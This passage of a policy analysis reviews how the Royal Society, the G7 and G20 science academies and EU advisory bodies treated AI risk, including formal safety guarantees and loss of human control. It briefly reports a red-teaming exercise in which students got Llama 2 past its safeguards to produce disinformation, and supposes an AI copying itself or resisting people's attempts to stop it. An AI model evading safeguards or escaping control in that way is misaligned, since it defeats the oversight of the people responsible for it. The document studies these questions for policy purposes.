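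The Society had held its own safety meeting in the week before the summit, where ministers, scientists and technology experts discussed near-term risks and how likely they were. The Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024) describes a related exercise on 25 October, in which 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science tried to get past a language model's safeguards. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Smith reported that a few hours with Meta's Llama 2 were enough to produce false and misleading material about climate change and COVID-19. This showed that the safeguards were weak, but it showed less about how much harm the model would add, since people can write such material themselves.

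Smith, the president, thought existential risk was getting too much attention. Smith wrote that "we should be careful to separate reality from the hype", because hype could distract people from privacy, biased decisions, misinformation and changes to work. The Society had already studied these problems. Smith did not say which of the worried Fellows' arguments were hype, or why.

The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences took a more balanced position in their statement after the summit. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the Academy of Medical Sciences, they called it crucial to address both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

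Further down, the academies gave more weight to near-term risks. They wrote that longer-term risks "are important" but that near-term risks "must be addressed", because these could "erode trust and hinder adoption of beneficial new technologies". This is a reason to address near-term risks, but it does not help a government decide how much effort to put into preventing a catastrophe, which would matter whether or not people trusted AI. The academies did not define existential risk, estimate its likelihood or propose a specific measure against it.

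The academies promised to champion AI safety standards that took account of ethical and social questions. They also promised to make sure that experts from all their fields could help new national and international bodies with "horizon scanning and responding to risks". Horizon scanning means looking for early signs of new dangers. The statement has no timetable and names no project, so it is hard to judge whether the academies have kept these promises.

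Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's new AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Royal Society's London home. The institute tests advanced models regardless of their eventual use. This departed from the Society's 2017 advice to leave such questions to each sector's regulators.

### Science in the age of AI

The Society's next report, *Science in the Age of AI*, came out on 28 May 2024. Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford and a vice-president of the Society, chaired the working group. A presentation about the report (Chowdhury, 2024) listed eight other members, including the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli and staff from Siemens, Microsoft Research and the OECD. The group drew on interviews with Fellows, workshops, a history of the field and a study of patents. The Society says more than 100 scientists contributed. The patent data stopped in 2021, before the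 release of ChatGPT.

The group mainly argued that opaque AI tools could make science less reliable. Researchers often cannot explain how a complex model reached its result. If a company owns the model, other scientists may also lack the code, data or computing power they need to repeat the work, so mistakes may go unnoticed. The Royal Society's press release, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), refers to a growing number of AI-based studies that other researchers cannot reproduce. The group also feared that career pressures would reward scientists more for being "good at AI" than for being good at science.

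This argument combines two problems, models that can't be explained and lack of access to them, and the second seems more serious. Scientists can test some results without knowing how a model reached them. For example, a laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's structure by measuring the structure. But if a study depends on a commercial model that the company later withdraws, nobody can repeat it exactly, however well they understand the method. The case for open data and code is therefore stronger than the case for making every model explainable.

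The report's main recommendations follow from these concerns. The Society wanted open-science, environmental and ethical frameworks for AI-based research, which could include access to training data. It called for investment in shared computing and data facilities, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, to help university researchers keep up with companies. It also wanted researchers to learn more about AI, and asked funders and developers to make scientific AI tools easier for non-specialists to use.

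On misuse and safety, the Society discussed mostly dangers within research. The Royal Society's *Artificial Intelligence and ethics* gives the report's main ethical concerns as bias, invented information, the deliberate corruption of data, environmental costs and the possible misuse of AI in science. The Society suggested using red teaming to test what people might do with AI models, as its students had done before the summit.

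The report mentions the wider debate only in the introduction to its executive summary, where the Royal Society observed that warnings about AI's risks to humanity had become a mainstream political issue. The Society then said the report did not cover "the potential of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The summary ends with eight topics for future research, including computing, skills, intellectual property and energy use, but none is about dangerous misuse or human control of AI.

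The Society was open about leaving general AI out of its report on scientific practice, and any such report has to omit some things. But general AI is important to the future of science, because a system that could do all of a scientist's work would change research far more than the tools the group examined.

### The US-UK forum

Two weeks after the report came out, the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a forum on the same subject in London. They had also held a joint workshop on AI in May 2019. The Royal Society's note of that workshop, *AI*, warns that the technology could reinforce social divisions and bias.

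The organisers of the 2024 forum did not ask participants to produce conclusions or recommendations. *An inflection point for scientific research*, the National Academy of Sciences' summary of the discussions, attributes the opinions it reports to the speakers. Many described what AI had made possible in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and weather forecasting. Others described problems with the evidence. Xiaoxuan Liu of the University of Birmingham reported that fewer than 5 percent of skin cancer datasets record skin colour, so doctors cannot easily tell which patients a diagnostic tool will work for.

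Victoria Stodden of the University of Southern California argued that, as discoveries become harder to explain, scientists should put more emphasis on whether they can verify the results. This would solve part of the problem that the Society's report had raised, and would work best in fields where checking a result takes few resources and gives a definite answer.

The background section of the National Academy of Sciences summary states that "AI is ultimately a tool" and that its value to science depends on how people apply it. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point when he presented a report by the US president's science advisers, which stated that AI should complement human scientists rather than replace them.

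Some speakers expected AI to become much more independent. Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at the California Institute of Technology, thought it might eventually automate the whole scientific cycle of building, testing and revising models. Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist, imagined AI systems that write papers and collaborate with researchers. It is difficult to call such a system just a tool, because unlike a microscope, it could choose the next experiment. If it does, its users need evidence that it is pursuing the goal they gave it, and careful use alone will not provide that.

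### Statements since 2025

The forum summary appeared at least 14 months after the meeting, since it cites web pages that its editors consulted in August 2025. Smith and Marcia McNutt, then the presidents of the two academies, wrote the preface. They called AI one of the most profound technological revolutions of the time, and named transparency, reproducibility, ethical use and fair access as the questions to address. The Society's 2024 report had raised largely the same concerns. The presidents did not mention catastrophic risk.

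An essay by Noble for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, written after the 2024 report, is also about trust in science. The Royal Society's undated *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers the Society's own work. In it, the Society promises to use AI actively, but makes people responsible for the most critical scientific judgements.

The Society has contributed to other bodies' work on frontier AI. It has signed joint statements with the other G7 academies and was an outside reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reviewing that report fits the four academies' promise to help with horizon scanning, but it does not necessarily mean the Society agreed with the final version.

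### Whether the Society chose the right subjects

The Society's reports treat AI mainly as a tool for science and industry that needs the public's trust. There is a good case for this focus. The Society's Fellows know how research goes wrong, and few other institutions could have examined reproducibility across so many fields. In 2023 there was much less evidence about loss of control than about biased data, misleading explanations and studies that others could not repeat, and a confident prediction about loss of control could have damaged the Society's reputation. The new AI Safety Institute was also better equipped to test advanced models.

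The argument against the Society is that it was free to choose its subjects and could have studied catastrophic risk. Some of its Fellows thought the danger was real, while Smith, its president, worried about hype. Testing such a disagreement against the evidence is one of the most useful things an academy can do, and Smith's call to separate reality from hype would have been a good task for a working group.

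The Society's distinction between near-term and longer-term risks also depends on how quickly AI improves, which none of the three reports examined closely. In 2017 the Society considered developments up to ten years ahead and set aside human-level AI. Chatbots that could handle a wide range of tasks reached the public less than six years later. Their arrival shows that "longer-term" was an uncertain label, though not that catastrophe is near.

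Another weakness of treating trust as a goal is that distrust is reasonable if a technology is dangerous. The Society recognised this in its 2019 briefing, warning that explanations could create false confidence. The four academies gave no such warning in their statement and treated lost trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

Each of the Society's reports was a reasonable use of its expertise, but there is a stronger objection to the series as a whole, which did not study whether people could keep the most capable AI systems under control. The Society could have done so without predicting a catastrophe. Its 2019 briefing had already raised the question of how people can tell whether an explanation of an AI system's behaviour is true. Studying that question in the most capable models would have suited the Society's expertise and given governments some evidence about whether people could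 control them.

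## Joint statements of the G7 science academies

Each year the science academies of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) send their governments short joint statements before the leaders meet. They wrote about digital technology in 2018 and about AI in 2019, 2024 and 2025. These statements go further on human control of AI than the US academies' or the Royal Society's own reports, perhaps because academies can agree on a sentence of advice more easily than on a full assessment.

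### How the academies write a statement

The Royal Society started the meetings of the G7 academies in 2005, when Britain held the G7 presidency, according to the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei (2024), Italy's national academy. The presidency passes to another country each year, and that country's academy leads the work and chooses the themes. The Leopoldina (2025) explained that the themes relate to the summit's agenda and concern problems that require several countries to act together.

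Expert groups from the academies draft the texts, and each academy reviews and approves them. The academies presented their statements to President Emmanuel Macron on 19 May 2026, according to the Royal Society of Canada (2026). They also sent the statements to each G7 government through the sherpas, the officials who prepare the summit for each leader. The summit opened in Évian on 15 June, so governments had less than four weeks to use the advice.

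In 2024 the academies finished earlier, giving their statements to Italy's sherpa, Elisabetta Belloni, on 12 April. The Royal Society of Canada (2024) reported that the texts then went to every G7 government. But the Science Council of Japan's annual report, *日本学術会議活動報告* (2024), records their formal handover to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 7 June, days before the leaders met in Apulia. By then, officials have usually negotiated most of what the leaders will sign.

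The Royal Society of Canada's *Advancing Science for Society* (2025) describes the G7 academies' 2025 joint statements as the result of a year's work by an oversight committee, teams of authors and peer reviewers, and experts from each academy. The published statements name the presidents who signed them but not the reviewers, whereas a US consensus study lists both its authors and its reviewers.

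All seven G7 science academies signed the 2025 statement on AI and data. Academies can refuse to sign, so their approval was not automatic. That same year, the Leopoldina, the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences abstained from a statement on migration, which was published with the other four academies' signatures and no explanation for the abstentions.

Some of the academies are more independent of their governments than others. Japan's prime minister formally appoints the members of the Science Council of Japan, and in 2020 the prime minister at the time did not appoint six of the Council's candidates and gave no reason. The Council was still asking for their appointment in 2024, while the government planned to turn the Council into a separate legal body.

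### AI statements from 2018 to 2026

The academies have seldom chosen AI as a theme. The *Science 7* page of the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group lists 50 academy statements from 2005 to 2023, including a few written for the G20. Only one, from 2019, has AI in its title, and none from 2020 to 2023 was about AI. The statements of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, dealt with climate risks, the health of older people and the oceans.

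| Year | Main subject | Most demanding request on AI safety | Human control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Digital technology | Machine learning that non-specialists can interpret | Not discussed |
| 2019 | AI and society | Possibly "provably correct systems" where people are vulnerable | Discussed for weapons only |
| 2024 | AI and society | Formal safety guarantees before deployment | Described as a growing risk |
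| 2025 | Data security | Research into controlling advanced AI | Loss of control listed as a potentially serious risk |
| 2026 | Satellites, the Arctic, brain health | No statement on AI | No statement on AI |

The G7 science academies discussed AI as one of several technologies, along with blockchain and crowdsourcing, in *Realizing Our Digital Future and Shaping Its Impact on Knowledge* (2018). They described five challenges: unequal access, unreliable information, opaque systems, changes to work, and ethics. They mentioned military AI only in brackets, as an example of a technology that needed clear ethical guidelines.

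The academies' most demanding technical request was that developers make machine learning "interpretable by non-specialists", so that the public could scrutinise it. In the same text they acknowledged that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, produces results that are hard to explain. They thought it might need other forms of accountability. Specialists did not understand these results themselves, so nobody yet knew how to meet the request. In 2024 the academies asked for proof instead of explanation, which nobody yet knew how to supply either.

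### The 2019 statement

The academies met in France in March 2019 and devoted a statement to AI, published in May as the Académie des sciences' *Artificial intelligence and society* (2019). They described AI as having succeeded at a series of specialised tasks, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and most of their advice was about the faults of specialised systems.

The academies expected AI to eliminate some jobs, create others and change many, but found the existing forecasts too uncertain to rely on. They wanted people to receive enough information to challenge an important decision, for example by refusing a treatment an AI system suggested. They also warned that a system that keeps learning after release can develop racial or gender bias, so someone has to monitor its output.

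The academies worried about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding to. They feared these weapons could start an arms race, make war more likely, or help terrorists and oppressive governments. They noted that some organisations wanted a ban, but did not endorse one themselves. If there was no ban, they wanted every such weapon to comply with the laws of war and a specific person to remain accountable for its use. In 2024 they repeated most of these fears and again did not choose between a ban and strict regulation.

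One of the G7 science academies' eight recommendations in 2019 was that AI systems be safe and secure, which "may require provably correct systems" in applications involving vulnerable people. The academies discussed this idea again only in a section on robots. Robots were moving out of separate factory areas into spaces shared with people, so the academies wanted engineers to certify and formally verify the robots' software. They therefore saw proof as a protection against accidents with machines, and did not connect it with keeping control of highly capable AI.

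The statement ends by warning that people often overestimate the pace of technological change, and that "fantasy narratives" influence popular ideas of robotics and AI more than scientific evidence does. The academies did not say which narratives. A minister could easily have read this as a reason to dismiss any concern about losing control of AI, since that is a common film plot. The academies could have prevented this misreading by distinguishing the films from the research on the same question.

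The 2019 remark about pace now looks mistaken. Three and a half years later, the public had access to a chatbot that could write essays and computer programs, and AI has improved very quickly since. The academies were unwise to treat overestimation as the only likely error, though they had good reason to be cautious after decades in which AI researchers had promised too much.

### The 2024 statement

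The G7 science academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024) has the same title as their 2019 statement but different priorities. It has 12 numbered points. The British Academy also signed it, because academies of the humanities and social sciences took part that year.

The academies wrote that, as AI systems become more capable and pose greater risks to human control, "formal safety guarantees will be required before deployment can proceed". They stated this growing risk as fact, without evidence or an estimate of its size. They also asked for strict testing, monitoring after release and, ideally, checks by independent bodies.

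Three other points also concern powerful systems:

- **Red lines.** Society should decide, through regulators and democratic processes, what AI must not do. Developers should then have to show that their systems do not cross these lines.
- **Open models.** Decisions on whether developers may release powerful models for anyone to download should be under democratic oversight. The safety rules for other systems should apply to "all instances" of open ones.
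- **Alignment.** AI systems will gain influence, so people must align them with human values. Anyone deciding whether to use AI should know what this costs.

Under the proposal on red lines, a developer would need evidence that its product is safe, whereas normally a regulator needs evidence that a product is dangerous before stopping it. The US academies' committee on safety-critical machine learning reached a similar view in 2025, when it suggested that manufacturers show a system to be "sufficiently safe" before wide use. But the G7 academies did not propose any specific red lines. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether the line is crossed by any model that copies itself to another computer without permission, or only by one that keeps doing so after people try to stop it.

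The proposal on open models would be hard to enforce. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, and no regulator could find every copy. A government can realistically act only before release, so the first half of the proposal, on who may decide about release, matters much more than the second.

AI researchers generally use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. The academies used the word more loosely, discussing it together with ethics, cultural diversity and harm to vulnerable groups. A government could therefore claim to follow their advice by funding only work on bias.

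The academies that signed the 12-point statement may not have considered every point equally important, as some had shown different priorities at home. Adrian Smith, who signed for the Royal Society, had warned five months earlier that hype about existential risk could distract people from more immediate problems. The Science Council of Japan was drafting its own text on generative AI, with a provisional title about creating a society that accepts and uses the technology.

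The statement also kept some of the older emphasis on near-term risks. In its point on alignment, it adds that addressing these risks is critical for maintaining trust and encouraging people to adopt beneficial technologies. The four British academies had made the same argument in very similar words after the Bletchley Park summit. Two of them signed the G7 statement, so they may well have supplied the sentence.

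### Who drafted it

The academies do not appear to have published the drafters' names. The programme for the Rome meeting, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *S7 + SSH7 Academies Meeting* (2024), lists Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan, a member of the Lincei, as the presenter of the statement. Nicola Gatti of the Politecnico di Milano and Daniele Nardi of Sapienza University of Rome were the discussants. The Lincei directed the writing of all six statements that year, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. So Cesa-Bianchi is the most likely main author, but the programme does not list any of the three as a drafter.

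Knowing the author would help readers interpret the demand for formal guarantees. A specialist might have chosen the phrase for its precise technical meaning, or a committee might have used it as a strong way of saying "careful checks". The host academy, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, evidently did not consider formal guarantees the most important part of the text. Its summary of the statement omits the phrase, and the main technical demand there is for secure, transparent and reliable AI.

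### What a formal safety guarantee would require

The academies did not define a formal safety guarantee. In software engineering, the term most naturally means a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a written specification for every input it might receive, including those nobody thought of. Testing covers only some of those inputs.

An insulin pump that must never deliver more than two units an hour has the specification f(x) ≤ 2. If the last step of the pump's program replaces any larger number with 2, the proof that it meets the specification takes a few lines. Proofs about larger programs take far more work. Researchers needed years to prove that seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification.

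A neural network is harder because nobody wrote its behaviour as readable steps. Engineers can still prove some things about small networks by tracking ranges of values through them. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the system brakes only when this value exceeds 1.5, the engineer has proved that none of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges can make it brake.

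The ranges tend to become too wide with this method. Suppose two units always produce the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but an engineer who tracks each range separately can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1. After many layers, the final range may be too wide to prove anything useful.

Exact methods avoid this problem but need much more computation. In one common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good software can rule out most combinations in large groups, but frontier models have millions of units. The US committee on safety-critical machine learning saw no feasible way to extend such proofs to foundation models.

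The other problem is specification, which even unlimited computing power would not solve. An engineer can specify a maximum dose of insulin, but nobody has found a way to write "this system will not escape human control" as a mathematical condition on a model's output. Most of that output is text or code, and its effects depend on who reads it and where it runs. The same program could back up a company's files or help an AI agent copy itself to another machine. A proof would need an accurate mathematical description of the people and computers the model might affect.

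So if the academies meant the demand strictly, no frontier model could meet it now. AI systems that can prove difficult theorems may make the proofs much less work to produce. They could also suggest specifications, but people would still have to judge whether a specification captures what they mean by control.

Developers could offer narrower guarantees about the software around a model. For example, an AI system might control the valves in a chemical plant through a small program that rejects any command outside a safe range. Engineers could prove that this program works whatever commands the model sends, without understanding the model. The guarantee would not protect the plant if the model persuaded an operator to open a valve by hand, or if the range was wrong. It would still be useful, and governments could reasonably require it for dangerous equipment.

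The academies may have meant something weaker than mathematical proof, such as an official assurance based on strong evidence. Their requests for testing and for monitoring after release fit this reading, since both would matter less if a developer had already proved that a system was safe. Their earlier references to "provably correct systems" and formal verification fit the strict reading better. The two readings lead to very different policies. A government would set up a licensing process under the weaker reading, but under the strict one it would have to ban the most capable systems until there was a breakthrough in mathematics.

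One argument for the strict demand is that if people could not regain control of a system after a mistake, they would have no chance to learn from it, so it would make sense to wait for very strong evidence of safety. But few complex technologies have met such a standard. The US committee's test, which treats a technology as safe if its risk is below the level society tolerates, is more practical. A government could apply this test to loss of control too by setting a very low tolerated risk, although nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk. The 2024 statement would have been more useful if the academies had said which systems needed a guarantee and what evidence would count as one.

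### The 2025 statement

The academies addressed AI again in May 2025 in a statement called "Advanced Technologies and Data Security". They cited the *International AI Safety Report*, published that January, and listed several potentially serious risks, including loss of control, deliberate misuse, violations of human rights, lost livelihoods and environmental damage. The academies called the size and timing of these disruptions highly uncertain, but saw a consensus that scientists, developers and policymakers were not prepared.

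They then invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is not a good reason to delay protecting people from it. They concluded that it was crucial to invest in data security and in "research into how to harness and control advanced AI systems". This was a mild use of the principle, which governments have used to keep products off the market. The academies' own 2024 demand would have kept some AI systems off the market too.

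None of the 11 recommendations mentions research on control. Most are about data, including how to keep personal information confidential and how to ensure that training data represents the people a model will affect. The recommendations do not repeat the earlier demand for formal guarantees, although they do request data analysis methods with "verifiable guarantees", which would help regulators enforce the rules on data.

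The academies also became more favourable to open-source work, asking for funding for open-source developers because openness can strengthen security. But they repeated, almost word for word, their 2024 position that decisions on releasing powerful open models need democratic oversight and that the safety rules for proprietary systems must also apply to these models.

The G7 academies supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. Researchers from around the world would get computing power there, build datasets and learn from one another. It could help university scientists study the safety of large models, which few of them can afford to train, but it could also speed up the development of AI. The academies presented it as a matter of fair access and did not say how much of its work should concern safety.

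The academies made some claims in the statement without giving evidence. For example, they wrote that a ChatGPT query uses far more energy than a simple web search, but gave no figure or source. In the next sentence, they criticised other people's "unevidenced assertions" about energy. They may have been right on both points, but readers cannot check either from the text.

The source for the academies' discussion of loss of control is another panel's report, so the statement does not independently support that report's assessment. The statement does show that the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society were willing to tell heads of government that loss of control is a potentially serious risk, although neither had published a study of it.

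### No statement on AI in 2026

The three statements of May 2026 covered large satellite constellations, the Arctic and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026). Françoise Baylis, president of the Royal Society of Canada, called these subjects "urgent and strategic".

The academies choose only a few themes at a time and the host changes every year, so a subject can disappear from one year's statements without anyone deciding that it has become less important. A weakness of this format is that nobody has to check what happened to earlier recommendations or update them, and since 2024 the academies have not explained what a formal safety guarantee would involve.

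### Whether governments acted on the advice

The best evidence on the academies' influence is a comparison of academy and government texts from 2013 to 2023, which the InterAcademy Partnership commissioned. Ben Bleasdale of the consultancy CultureBase read 46 academy statements and 76 documents from G7, G8 and G20 summits, and sorted their contents into 42 themes. For each year, he recorded whether each theme was a major topic, a minor one or absent.

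The results fell into four patterns. Academies and governments wrote about many themes, such as climate change, in the same years. The academies seemed to write first about a few, such as neglected tropical diseases. Governments never gave much attention to some of the academies' themes, including how to assess researchers. Governments wrote first about other themes, including AI.

In the analysis, AI appears in government texts from 2016 and in academy statements from 2018. The G7 leaders adopted a "Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, a year before the academies wrote a statement on AI. The academies hope to warn governments about new problems, but the InterAcademy Partnership suggested that they may have been responding to governments' interest in AI instead of putting the subject on the agenda.

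The analysis shows only which texts mention a theme and when, so it cannot show that one group influenced the other. Bleasdale interviewed nobody, so the analysis would miss any subjects that academies raised with officials in private. Governments also produced many more documents than the academies, which gave them more chances to mention a subject first. A mention of AI may also have nothing to do with risk. For example, a government's 2016 promise to use AI for economic growth did not put it ahead of the academies on safety.

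As a remedy, the Partnership suggested that academies write about new subjects while scientists are still forming a consensus, and say so openly. This approach would suit AI well. It would be difficult in a US consensus study, which needs a sufficient evidence base, but a short joint statement could set out what is known, what experts dispute and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

The comparison ends before the 2024 statement, whose main demand has not become G7 policy. Developers in G7 countries have continued to release more capable models without formal guarantees. In October 2023, the G7 leaders had already published their own approach, the Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The academies cited it at the start of their statement. The code encouraged developers to help people identify AI-generated content, and six months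 later the academies asked for legally enforced standards to strengthen this policy.

The 2025 statement does not seem to have changed the leaders' priorities either. On 17 June 2025, about six weeks after the academies had warned of loss of control, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". The title emphasises prosperity, though leaders can pursue safety as well. NSERC, Canada's funding agency for science and engineering research, later held a meeting of research organisations to turn the statement's commitments into a plan (NSERC, 2025).

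### The G20 academies

The science academies of the G20 countries have held similar meetings since 2017. Their group, Science 20, includes academies from China, India, Brazil and Russia, so a joint position on AI risk would have influence in countries outside the G7.

The science academies of the G20 (S20) discussed AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2024, along with energy, health, social justice and the bioeconomy. The Japanese version of the resulting text, *人工知能* (2024), covers AI's ethics, social effects and regulation, and the sharing of knowledge about it. A notice at the top says that the text is the chair's summary of the discussions and that not every member necessarily shares its position. It therefore has less authority than the G7 statements, which each signatory approved, and it would be wrong to cite it as the agreed view of the Chinese or American academy.

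## The Leopoldina and the academy networks that advise the European Union

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the EU's research programmes, gets advice from academies through a permanent system called the Scientific Advice Mechanism. The Commission sets the question, as a sponsor does for a US committee. The academies advised it in 2024 on how scientists could make more use of AI, and in 2025 on the use of AI in emergencies. Germany's Leopoldina also publishes its own texts. In a 2024 contribution to its discussion series, three scholars dismissed the debate about AI ending humanity.

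### How academy advice reaches the Commission

Academies take part in the system through SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of networks that, according to the Scientific Advice Mechanism, represent around 110 academies. Five networks provided staff for the 2024 work on AI: Euro-CASE for engineering, FEAM for medicine, ALLEA for the sciences and humanities, YASAS for young academies, and Academia Europaea, whose members are individual scholars.

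Commission officials first write a scoping paper, which sets out the question and the points to cover. SAPEA then appoints a working group to write an evidence review report, which synthesizes the research and can include policy options. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, seven senior researchers, uses the review to write an opinion with recommendations.

The EU pays for SAPEA, though the British agency UKRI funds the work of two partners, Academia Europaea and Cardiff University, according to *We need a new European institute for AI in science* from acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. SAPEA therefore has little room to choose its own subjects. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists five reviews that SAPEA published from May 2022, and each answered a question from a Commissioner.

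One advantage of this process over a US consensus study is that readers can see which of the working group's ideas the advisors dropped, because SAPEA publishes its review separately from the advisors' opinion.

### A question about using AI faster

The scoping paper on AI in science is dated 4 July 2023, according to Verraes's slides, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2023). Its question was how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science" to make the EU more innovative and prosperous, strengthen its position in science and help solve social problems. The Commission wanted an answer by the first quarter of 2024, according to SAPEA's *Call for nominations of experts* (2023).

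The Commission's question presupposed that scientists should adopt AI faster, and asked only how. It did not ask whether some uses should spread more slowly, or whether developers could keep frontier models under control. The word "responsible" let the academies discuss risk, but mainly as a condition on how researchers use AI.

SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) left AI's wider effects on society out of its scope, explaining that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was meant to address them. The Act exempts AI systems used only for research, and SAPEA's foreword warned that many of the challenges of AI in science would probably fall outside it. The academies were therefore covering an area that the law did not. This division of labour was reasonable if the Act dealt well with everything else, but nobody had asked the academies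 to assess whether it did.

### The working group and its review

SAPEA received 172 nominations for a working group of six. It put scientific excellence first but also looked for early- and mid-career researchers and people who were not academy Fellows. Half of the final group were women, and two-thirds were in mid-career. This was a sensible way to choose, since reputation is a poor guide to accuracy.

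Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli of the Dalle Molle institute in Switzerland chaired the group. Rizzoli replaced Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who left in September 2023 after helping to select the members. All six members worked at universities or public research institutes, and SAPEA found no conflicts of interest. Unlike some US committees on AI, the group had no industry members, so it had less direct knowledge of how companies develop their newest models.

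The group did its review between October 2023 and January 2024. Specialists at Cardiff University searched the literature, and SAPEA held workshops with outside experts. Twenty-seven people attended a separate workshop on the future of AI in science, according to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). Independent scientists then reviewed the text, which came out on 15 April 2024, nine months after the request.

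### What the working group found

The working group was most concerned that companies had overtaken universities in machine learning. Academic institutions released the most significant machine learning systems until 2014, but companies now had far more computing power, data and skilled staff. The group also warned that research based on companies' closed models is hard to reproduce, and the Royal Society gave the same warning six weeks later.

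SAPEA also saw large benefits, for example in protein engineering, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting. It found no good evidence that AI could take over peer review, and scientists at one of its workshops thought people should keep doing this work.

Generative AI also helps "paper mills", companies that produce fake scientific papers, and the predatory journals that publish poor or fake work for a fee. SAPEA cited one firm's count of English-language predatory journals, which rose from about 1,000 in 2010 to at least 13,000 "today". The count comes from a 2020 article in *The Economist*, so the increase happened before ChatGPT, though AI may be making the problem worse.

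The working group based its definitions of research and misconduct on the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which ALLEA revised in 2023. The code covers how researchers behave, so it applies to a scientist who uses a chatbot to invent data but would not help a developer decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

The working group gave catastrophic risk much less space. SAPEA wrote in its policy chapter that malicious users of AI in biology could make a "biological catastrophe" possible, and that safeguards were necessary. The same chapter has a section headed "Broader social, collective and existential harms", which is one paragraph on carbon emissions, political instability and AI weapons. SAPEA does not explain in that paragraph which of these harms is existential, or mention loss of control.

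In the introduction to its review of how to speed up the use of AI, SAPEA wrote that artificial general intelligence "might still be out of immediate reach" and doubted that language models in their 2024 form would lead to it. It gave no timescale. This was an important question to leave open, because a laboratory would need very different safeguards for a system that could plan and run its own experiments.

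### From five options to an opinion

The working group offered five policy options. It had not reviewed any studies of how well such policies work, and it said the Commission would need more evidence before choosing among them.

Three of the seven advisors, Nicole Grobert, Alberto Melloni and Maarja Kruusmaa, drafted the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' 2024 opinion, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*, and all seven endorsed it. They consulted more experts, tested a draft on a sounding board in February 2024 and met stakeholders in March. The table compares SAPEA's options with the closest recommendations in the opinion.

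| SAPEA's option | The advisors' recommendation |
|---|---|
| A publicly funded European centre for AI research | A distributed institute, with a council to fund research that uses AI |
| Guidelines and best practices for AI in research | Regular updates to the Commission's existing guidelines, and standards for data |
| Training and better careers for researchers | AI training in every discipline, and measures to keep talent in Europe or attract it back |
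| Independent rankings of scientific journals | No rankings, but strict limits on AI tools in peer review |
| An institute to monitor threats from AI to society | A body to monitor AI in research, and tools for reporting misuse |

The last row shows the biggest change. SAPEA had proposed an "AI for social protection" institute, partly inspired by the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It would have looked for new threats to safety, security, democracy and the environment, and reported them to the EU's AI Office, which was then being set up under the AI Act. It could also have recommended limits on publishing research that might help someone make a biological weapon, and supported talks on binding rules for military AI.

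The advisors narrowed this to a body that would monitor the use of AI in science, including results that nobody can reproduce, misuse in scientific publishing, and companies that profit unfairly from public research. They did ask for tools to report misuse such as bioweapon development and hacking. They thought the AI Office could contribute on AI in general.

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors stated that its recommendations addressed the use of AI in research "as requested in the Scoping Paper". By that standard, the change was proper. A second monitoring body might also have duplicated the AI Office's work, although that office administers a law, while SAPEA wanted an institute that could do its own research and propose new policies. The narrow question therefore left the Commission without the one option that dealt mainly with dangers outside science, even though the academies' own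 experts had thought it worth considering.

The advisors also changed the design of the research centre. SAPEA had described a "super-centre" and noted the tension between a single site and a network. The advisors chose a network and named it EDIRAS, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. European Interest's *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say* explains the choice. The advisors wanted EDIRAS to help researchers in every field, especially those where few people use AI, rather than pursue a single flagship goal.

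### What the Commission did

The advice was non-binding, as ERA Portal Austria's *Scientific Advice Mechanism releases policy recommendations on AI uptake in R&I* (2024) pointed out, but the European Commission took up its central proposal. In April 2025 the Commission announced plans for a Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in *Researchers and innovators invited to shape Europe’s AI Strategy in Science* (2025). It published the full plan on 8 October in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025).

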